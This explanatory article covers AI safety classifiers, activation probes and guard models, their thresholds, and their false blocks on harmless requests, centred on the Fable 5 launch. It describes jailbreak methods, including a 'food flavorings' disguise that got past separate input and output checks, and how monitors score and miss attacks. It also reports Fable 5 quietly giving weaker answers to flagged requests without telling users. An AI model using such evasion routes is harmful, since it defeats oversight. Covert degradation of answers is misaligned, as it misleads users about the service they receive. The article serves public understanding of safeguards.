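# Safety classifiers that block language model answers: how they decide, why they are inconsistent, and why their refusals are hard to trace

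## What is a safety classifier, and how does its block differ from a model's refusal?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores text for prohibited content and can stop a language model from answering. Companies that deploy language models run these classifiers on both user messages and model output. A block occurs when a classifier stops the answer, whereas in a model refusal the model itself declines, in its own words, because its developers trained it to. Most of the public record on blocks concerns Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

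Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5.2 how research on snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. The answer stops after two sentences. A notice explains that the conversation has switched models, and an answer labeled Claude Opus 5 follows. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes this sequence for biology requests.

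Fable 5.2 wrote the two sentences and would have gone on writing. A separate classifier scored the text as it grew, and at some point the score rose above the limit for a block. The software that serves the model then cut the answer off, sent the student's question to Opus 5 and labelled the new answer with that model's name. Fable 5.2 never decided to decline. Anthropic's staff had already written the rules behind the classifier's training and set the limit.

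A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chat services usually stream the answer, which means they show each token while the model is still working on the rest. A classifier reads a piece of text and returns a number, commonly the probability between 0 and 1 that the text is harmful. The threshold is the score above which the system blocks. If the threshold is 0.8, the system blocks a question that scores 0.81 and lets the model answer one that scores 0.79, even if a human reader would see no difference between them. A false positive is a block on something harmless, like the student's question. Anthropic could avoid some false positives by raising the threshold, but more harmful requests would then get through.

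### The path from request to displayed answer

An input classifier scores only the request, so it can block an answer before the model has written anything. The request includes more than the user's last message. Anthropic's checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results, and material from connected services. Text that the user did not type, and may never have seen, can therefore trigger a block.

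An output classifier scores the answer alone, while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design developed at Anthropic in which the classifier produces a new score at every token. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the stream stops as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. The student's two sentences reached the screen because the early scores did not exceed it.

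An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request. It first scores the prompt by itself, and once the model starts to write, it scores the new tokens in batches, using the whole conversation as context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design after attackers found a gap between the separate input and output checks. The attackers had told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the output classifier received only the answer, which didn't show what the words stood for.

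An activation probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a language model's activations instead of from text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Because the model has already computed them, the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for a closer check.

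A probe uses the model's internal state, but its score is not a decision by the model, which may be partway through a helpful answer when the score rises. The company likens the signals a probe picks up to Claude's "gut intuitions", which obscures the difference between the probe's score and the model's decision.

### Three ways a request can fail

Software developers access Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *Handle streaming refusals*, part of Anthropic's current developer documentation, lists three ways the API can turn down a request. They differ in where they originate and in how they appear to the developer.

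| Source of the refusal | What the developer's program receives | What a person using an app sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and either no text or a partial answer | In Claude's own apps, a notice and an answer from another model, or a paused conversation if the user has turned switching off; for some categories, a block with no substitute answer |
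| Validation check on the input, including a copyright check | An error code in the 400 range | Whatever error message the app's developer wrote |
| The model itself | An ordinary text answer | Sentences in the model's own voice, under its own name |

Confusingly, the API labels a classifier's block a "refusal" but gives no special label to a refusal that the model writes, so a program can't distinguish the model's refusal from any other answer by its label. The API also counts a block as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

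Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories that can accompany a block: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. The category can be empty, and Anthropic tells developers to treat an empty value as normal and permanent.

Anthropic's documentation of this scheme has been inconsistent. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 guide on Anthropic's developer site, that classifier blocks and model refusals both carry the stop reason "refusal", and that the category shows which classifier acted. The streaming page covers models newer than that guide and classes model refusals as ordinary text. It is the better authority for late 2026, though software built from the June guide may still sort refusals by the older rule.

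After a model writes a refusal, the user can ask for the reason, add missing context, or narrow the question, and the model may then agree to help. Anthropic tells developers that after a block they should remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or clear the conversation, because continuing with the same history will lead to more blocks.

### Why add a second system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the method, acknowledges that models remain vulnerable even after extensive training to refuse harmful requests, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. Users get past that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request, for example with a role play or a cipher, so that the model complies. A classifier can still catch the resulting answer because it is separate from the model that the jailbreak fooled.

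Sharma and colleagues measured how much this helps, using automated jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The main test used only attacks built with techniques absent from the classifiers' training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 14 percent of the attempts with its refusal training alone, and 95 percent with input and output classifiers added. The researchers had already discarded attacks that failed against a version of the model with no refusal training, so the 14 percent covers only attacks that had worked on that version.

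A second comparison used prompts from people Anthropic had invited to break an earlier prototype. The version of Claude without refusal training gave a substantially harmful answer to about 16 percent of a sample of these prompts, and refusal training lowered the figure only to about 14 percent. An input classifier lowered it to 2 percent, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5 percent. The starting figure is surprisingly low, and the researchers suspect that the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. That would make the small drop from 16 to 14 percent a poor measure of what refusal training achieves, but it would less easily explain the larger drop with the classifiers.

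Classifiers fail too. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty on the first-generation system revealed one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

A company can also retrain a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, it rewrote the classifier's constitution (the written rules that separate allowed from prohibited content), generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's own tests, biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85 percent less often. To get the same result through refusal training, Anthropic would have had to change the model that also writes every other answer.

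The same separation lets a company offer one model with different sets of classifiers. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but Mythos 5, which it released only to selected organisations, lacks some of Fable 5's classifiers.

The third advantage is that a classifier can be trained to block a specific behaviour. Days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it when the US government imposed export controls on the model. One issue at the time was an Amazon report about a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a classifier against the behaviour in the report, and the company says it blocks that technique over 99 percent of the time. Classifiers can also be broad, and Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier at Fable 5's launch very broad.

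### A decision the user cannot question

Despite these advantages, a separate classifier has a drawback for users. An answer has to pass both the model and the classifier, but users can only converse with the model. The classifier produces a score without written reasons, and a user who protests that the request was innocent only adds text to a conversation that still contains the message that triggered the block.

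Rob Patro ran into this on the day Fable 5 was first released. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and he wanted help rewriting it in another programming language. He submitted a detailed plan with implementation and testing instructions, and the system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8 (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). He had already ported several of his laboratory's other programs, mostly with the help of earlier Opus models, and those jobs had gone fairly smoothly.

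Patro wanted to know why this one failed. The task was translating code, but the code deals with RNA, which may have triggered a biology classifier. A user in his position cannot test this guess by asking the system that made the decision. Fable 5 had not started an answer, so there was no reasoning from the model to examine either.

### From moderation filters to most Claude models

Separate filters are older than Anthropic's classifiers. In 2022 OpenAI offered developers a moderation tool that scored text for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an open guard model (a safety classifier that is itself a language model). In work published in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues still described refusal training alone as the usual arrangement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

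No participant in a paid trial found a universal jailbreak against the first prototype in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. But it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's own website, which was too many to be practical. A more practical revision increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

Both figures are now out of date, and the first covered only classifiers for chemical weapons. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers used the same method to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that a redesigned system for that wider group of weapons flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, and Anthropic said it needed roughly 1 percent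 more computation.

For most of 2025, the classifiers covered few subjects. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters aimed only at those weapons, says they sometimes catch legitimate requests, and suggests using the older Sonnet 4 when that happens. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that also covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic reported that these classifiers triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.38 because it counts whole sessions, which may contain many requests, and covers far more subjects.

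By late 2026, classifiers that can block or reroute a request were standard across Anthropic's newer models, from Fable 5.2 down to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. What they cover depends on each model's abilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 does not hand biology questions to another model, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. When they flag a question about virology or toxicology, Opus 5 answers instead.

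## How does a classifier decide to block?

The biology classifier that guards Fable 5 is based on a constitution, a set of written rules. A language model used the rules to generate a large set of example conversations, and the classifier learned from these to give harmful text a higher score than harmless text. When a user asks a question, the system only computes a score and compares it with a threshold, without referring to the rules.

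### From written rules to a trained classifier

A constitution has a prohibited half and a permitted half. Sharma and colleagues published an example on chemical weapons that prohibits help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and with scaling up their production. It permits lists of common medications, explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The researchers call the permitted half essential for limiting blocks on harmless requests. Without it, most of the chemistry in a classifier's training data would be dangerous, so the classifier could learn to treat chemical vocabulary itself as a sign of harm.

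The examples come from a helpful-only model, which is a language model without refusal training. It writes requests that span the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out any refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier trains on many versions of the same forbidden question. They also add harmless text collected from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations.

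Each synthetic example gets its label from the category used to generate it. This makes labeling easy, but the classifier learns largely from model-generated conversations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the classifier might improve with training data closer to real traffic and synthetic examples near the boundary between allowed and prohibited content.

The classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that the researchers train further on this data. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku for their practical version. Their input classifier reads the request inside a template that describes the task and predicts the verdict as the next token. Their output classifier has an extra layer that produces the running score, and this layer learns to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Larger classifiers generally caught more harmful text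 at a fixed false positive rate, and so did classifiers trained on more examples or more kinds of disguise.

The classifier learns the rules only from examples, so editing a rule has no effect until someone generates new data and retrains it. Before the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to spell out benign uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. After retraining, staff checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

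The constitution is therefore a good guide to what Anthropic wants the classifier to do. But the classifier's behaviour depends on what it learned from the examples, so it can block a request that the written rules allow, or allow one that they prohibit.

### Where the threshold comes from

A trained classifier can rank texts from least to most suspicious, but people still have to choose where in that ranking blocking should start. Anthropic's researchers choose that point by measuring the flag rate, the share of all traffic the classifier blocks, on ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

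Suppose an engineer runs a new classifier over 10,000 WildChat conversations and sorts them by score. To get a flag rate of 0.1 percent, the engineer sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. A score above the threshold means that the text looks at least as suspicious as the top one in a thousand ordinary conversations, not that it has some fixed chance of being harmful, such as 80 percent. If the company retrains the classifier, the scores shift and the engineer has to reset the threshold, even if the rules haven't changed.

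Sharma and colleagues had two classifiers to set, so they tried many pairs of thresholds. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits on false positives:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 percentage points more than a system without classifiers;
- on single WildChat requests, at most 5 percent;
- on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, at most 5 percentage points more than a system without classifiers.

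The researchers decided in advance how many harmless requests they would let the classifier block for better protection, and they tolerated far more errors on requests that looked suspicious.

A classifier's refusal rate on public conversations only loosely predicts its refusal rate in a real product. Cunningham and colleagues set their single-exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users, but it refused 0.038 percent of production traffic. The researchers do not analyse the gap, but those volunteers may ask different things from Claude's customers.

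### How the probe computes its score

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs an activation probe with a text classifier.

At each token, Sonnet 4.5 computes a list of activations in each of its layers. The probe joins these lists into one, multiplies every activation a by a weight w, sums the products and adds a constant b:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

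The result z is the logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A function called the sigmoid converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1 to about 0.73, and a logit of −1 to about 0.27. Training sets the weights and the constant, and after that the probe applies the same calculation to every input.

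The probe also needs very little computation. In the paper's example, a model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, and the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method back to a diagnostic technique that researchers used to find out what information a model holds and in which layer. The use of probes as safety monitors is more recent.

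A single token can produce a high logit even when the text is harmless, such as the name of a poison in an essay about a detective novel. The system therefore averages the logits of neighbouring tokens. During training, the probe's score at each position is the mean of the last 16 logits. Suppose 15 of them are −2 and one is +6. The +6 alone would give a probability of harm above 0.99, but the mean is −1.5, which gives about 0.18. In tests, a window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

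In live use, the system replaces the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average. It blends each new logit into a running average in a fixed proportion, so older tokens gradually lose influence and the software stores only one number. The researchers used this kind of average in their tests but never trained a probe with it.

Because the classifier averages token scores, it may block a request over a stretch of text in which many tokens scored moderately high. A user who looks for a single forbidden word may therefore not find one.

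Anthropic's researchers tested an earlier version of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people tried to extract information about weapons. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks when it read all of the model's layers, and more when it read fewer. Its miss rate with all layers nearly matched that of a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block on its own.

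### Escalation and the final score

When the probe's score exceeds an escalation threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The paper does not give the thresholds in use, so this example assumes a blocking threshold of 0. If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −1.5, the final score is 0.55 − 0.675 = −0.125 and the exchange passes. If the classifier gives −1.0 instead, the final score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and the system blocks the exchange.

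Alone, the text classifier rates both exchanges as probably harmless. Its logit of −1.5 for the first corresponds to an 18 percent probability of harm, and its logit of −1.0 for the second corresponds to 27 percent. The second exchange is still blocked because the probe's logit has slightly more weight. With the probe's logit at 1.0, the text classifier's logit would have to be below about −1.22 for the exchange to pass.

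After a request is escalated, the formula still includes the probe's score in the sum, so the text classifier can outweigh that score but not remove it. This differs from Anthropic's comparison of escalation to passing a request up to a manager, which suggests that the more capable classifier takes over the decision.

Adding the scores should help because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The probe uses the protected model's activations, while the classifier uses the text. On the stored attacks, two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this average on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

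If the probe tends to rate harmless science too high, its weight of 0.55 also carries part of that error into the averaged score. The paper does not measure how often this happens in the final system.

The escalation threshold determines which exchanges get a further check, and the blocking threshold determines which are blocked. In an earlier design with two text classifiers, the researchers set the escalation threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and they based the second classifier's threshold on how often it flagged ordinary conversations. A low escalation threshold uses some computation but blocks nobody by itself. Setting it high would be more dangerous, because an exchange that isn't escalated gets no further check.

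### What the system did with real traffic

Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real traffic but its verdicts did not affect what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent.

Out of 1,000,000 exchanges, then, about 55,000 would go to the text classifier and 500 would be blocked. The other 945,000 would pass on the probe's score alone. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would be blocked, and users would never learn that the rest had been flagged.

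Some of those 500 blocks may have been correct. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05 percent as the share of all queries that the system refused, but Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The announcement would be accurate only if almost every blocked query had been harmless, and neither document reports how many were. The system would therefore have wrongly blocked at most 500 queries in a million that month.

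Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems: their own rebuilt version of the first-generation design, two intermediate designs and the final one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the rebuilt first-generation system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
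|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (rebuilt first generation) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined (final system) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system blocks 0.050 percent of exchanges, about 32 percent less than the rebuilt first-generation system. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, based on the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues published for the first system, but that figure covered only chemical weapons. The two intermediate designs blocked less than the final system, at 0.038 percent and, for the cascade of two text classifiers, 0.036 percent. The final system blocks nearly 40 percent more traffic than that cascade.

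Small differences between these rates deserve little weight because the systems guarded different models in testing, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, whose users may ask different things. The paper is also unclear about the measurement period. Its main text describes a month of shadow deployment, while an appendix attributes the refusal rates in the comparison to the first week after each system was deployed.

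The reduction in computing is much clearer. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one used about 77 percent of the computing because it processed all the traffic, while only about 10 percent reached the larger one. The probe does that first screening with almost no computing, and the total fell by a factor of about eight. Invited testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to get past the system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

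### A probe with a memory

Anthropic's probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. Its only record of earlier text is the running average, although the model's activations already reflect that text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. This probe keeps a compact summary of the conversation and updates it at each token. It has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, still far fewer than a language model.

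The labels are also finer-grained. Cunningham and colleagues gave each exchange one label, even when it contained a harmful request followed by a refusal. Reflection AI's team had a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. The probe can therefore learn to raise its score on the request and lower it once Beam declines.

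With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7 percent. Alfano and colleagues note, however, that probes alone usually perform worse than language-model classifiers, so developers tend to pair the two.

Two features of the test limit what it shows about wrongful blocks. A 5 percent flag rate is 50 times the 0.1 percent that Anthropic's researchers aimed for, although Reflection AI deliberately chose difficult harmless conversations. The labelling model also answered a chain of policy questions about each chunk, and the test scored only the chunks for which every possible outcome agreed. This excluded many of the ambiguous cases in which a classifier is most likely to block something harmless.

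### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first check identifies the topic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that determines whether a message is related to biology. If it is, the message goes to a reasoning monitor, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before reaching a verdict. The monitor places the content in a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The checks cover the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

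OpenAI's topic filter should send a homework question about photosynthesis on to the monitor, because the question is plainly biology. Anthropic's probe was trained to score harm, so it should let the same question through at once. OpenAI's filter only determines what the monitor checks, whereas Anthropic's probe contributes more than half of the final score. A false alarm from OpenAI's filter uses some extra time and computing, and it leads to a block only if the monitor also makes a mistake.

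OpenAI published the recall and precision of each stage. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are flagged correctly. The topic filter had a recall of 96.0 percent and a precision of 73.7 percent. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8 percent and a precision of 64.7 percent, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged fell outside the prohibited categories. OpenAI says it favoured recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

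These percentages do not apply to everyday use. OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and a monitor will do worse on these than on ordinary biology questions.

By July 2026, the system had expanded to cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read activations, like Anthropic's probe. When these classifiers detect signs of possible harmful content, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. If the check finds the content harmful, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes.

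On Sol and Terra, the topic stage uses both activation-based and older classifiers, and an alarm from any of them triggers escalation. This catches more harmful material but also sends more harmless material to the monitor. In Anthropic's weighted sum, by contrast, a low score from one part can cancel a high score from the other.

In OpenAI's tests, the full system caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. The card reports no precision for the system, so its error rate on harmless requests is unknown. The same request can also be blocked on one account but not another, because OpenAI gives verified security researchers and life-science organisations some help that it otherwise restricts.

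OpenAI still uses separate classifiers with its newest model. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, in versions with and without the biology classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without them rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off. The external safeguards appear to have compensated for a gap in the early version's own training.

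### Guard models that read the rules

OpenAI's monitor also differs from Anthropic's text classifier in that it can take the policy it is supposed to enforce as input. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which developers can download and run. Each model takes a written policy and the text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples.

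The main advantage is that the rules can be changed quickly. A video game forum could write a rule about posts on cheating, apply it immediately and reword it when the decisions look wrong. To make the equivalent change to Fable 5, Anthropic needed new data and had to retrain the classifier. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, to start new products under strict policies and loosen them as the company learns more about the risks. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

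Reading and reasoning take computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing, while Anthropic says its probe-based system requires about 1 percent extra computing. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them helps explain why OpenAI runs small, fast filters first and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background without holding up the answer.

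OpenAI concedes that gpt-oss-safeguard can also be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier in three different ways. All three versions stopped fewer attacks than the specially trained Haiku classifiers, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a general-purpose model with no special training in applying policies, so the comparison is weaker evidence about newer guard models.

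Even a guard model that reads its rules may decide by comparing a score with a threshold. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky with Shieldstral, a guard model that accepts a new policy each time it runs. The researchers gave it the full policy and asked ten questions about each post, one for every type of harm. If all ten scores were below 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise, it got the label with the highest score. A post that scored 0.49 on every question would therefore pass, but a single score of 0.51 would be enough to fail a post even if its other scores were close to zero.

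The same work used Llama Guard 4, which was trained on its own list of harms. The researchers could replace that list with Bluesky's categories in the prompt, so the boundary between the two kinds of guard model is not strict.

A guard model may not follow the policy it has been given. *LPG* (2026) reports that models which reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on safety patterns learned in earlier training. If a developer writes an exception for medical questions, the guard model might still block them. *LPG* addresses this by limiting the reasoning to three fixed stages, beginning with the intent behind the text. *SingGuard* (2026) instead uses training examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules, so the model has to apply the rules to label them correctly.

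Several newer guard models save computation by reasoning only when a case seems to need it. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives a separate verdict for each policy and, in its adaptive mode, writes out reasoning only for the policies it predicts will be hard to apply. *SingGuard* has a mode that first outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and stops there if its confidence is high. If it continues, a hasty first verdict can bias its reasoning, so its training was adjusted to weaken this effect.

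Written reasoning is popular in guard models, but the evidence that it improves their verdicts is limited. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guard models trained on the same material with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. The version without reasoning, LeanGuard, used about a hundredth of the computation and caught far more harmful content when the researchers allowed very few false positives. However, LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the researchers suspect that current tests are too easy for reasoning to help. Judging a long conversation under an unfamiliar policy would be a harder test, and closer to what OpenAI uses its Safety Reasoner for.

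## Why are harmless requests blocked, and how often?

Anthropic's classifiers block some harmless requests by mistake and others on purpose. The deliberate blocks make up the safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless but closely resemble forbidden ones. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in the summer of 2026, it explained that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass a classifier with such a margin, and that users see the model refuse reasonable requests as a result.

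A company needs a margin because harmful and harmless requests overlap. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and so does anyone who wants to release that pathogen. Anthropic points out that capable attackers exploit this overlap by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier scores the text of a request, which may be the same in both cases, so it can't let every vaccine researcher through without also letting through anyone who can write like one.

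The margin also stops some jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would let the request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would still block it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Anthropic adds that many jailbreaks are minor and unblock only some of the requests in the margin, so the attacker gets help with something that was probably harmless anyway.

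The classifier is also supposed to block questions on dual-use topics, which could serve either medicine or weapons, even when a virologist has a legitimate reason to ask. The virologist would call that block a false positive, but Anthropic might not. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block" and mentions the margin separately, but its August 2026 post on biology counts blocks within the margin as false positives. Anthropic could therefore correctly report that false positives have fallen even if a working virologist sees no change.

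### Rare harm and the cost of a mistake

Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. The numbers in this example are invented. A company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. It also blocks 0.05 percent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 5,000 requests. (Anthropic's 2026 research system flagged the same share of traffic.) The proportion of blocks that are correct is then:

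95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9 percent

The classifier wrongly blocks one in 2,000 harmless requests, yet more than 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the 10 million were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9,500 and wrongly block 4,995 others, so about 66 percent of its blocks would be correct. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful material than live traffic does, which is another reason the 64.7 percent precision of OpenAI's reasoning monitor may not match the share of its blocks that are correct in everyday use.

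The company in the example could raise its threshold. Suppose that this halves the wrongful blocks to 2,500 but also lowers the catch from 95 harmful requests to 85. For each additional harmful request that gets through, 250 harmless ones escape a block. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one, then blocking does less damage on average when:

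p × M > (1 − p) × B

If letting a harmful request through does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests just above that cutoff will be harmless, and the company blocks them knowing this. If a weaker model answers blocked requests and this halves the harm of a wrongful block, the cutoff falls to about 1 in 20,000.

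No company can apply this rule exactly, because nobody knows how much harm a biological attack that a model helped to cause would do, and a classifier's score is not an exact probability. The formula still shows why two people who agree on every fact about a classifier can disagree about where to set its threshold.

### Fable 5's classifiers since June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with two unusually broad classifiers. One blocked almost all biology questions, and the other covered cybersecurity with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. The *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards.

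Users immediately noticed Fable 5 blocking harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that a writer who asked "What is protein?" was switched to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The article judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. The software developer Addy Osmani lost access to Fable 5 over a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine defensive work on incident response and basic forensics.

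*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article on the technology site The Register, describes more cases. One user had trouble editing the résumé of an application security architect. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation, reported that the system switched models on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!".

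The greeting alone is unlikely to have caused Famulare's block, since other people could greet Fable 5 without being blocked. He ruled out repository content, tool calls and file reads as causes. He does not mention stored memory in his report, but the classifiers also read it, so text about his field may have reached them that way. Nobody has published a confirmed cause.

Another classifier covered frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. At first, Fable 5 answered flagged requests less effectively without telling the user, instead of switching to another model (passage quoted in Willison, 2026). After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a spokesperson also warned users might see more false positives. The company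 reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it must cover more requests than a hidden one to be equally hard to evade.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of the US export controls. It restored the model on July 1 with the new cybersecurity classifier it had trained against the technique in Amazon's report, and acknowledged that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

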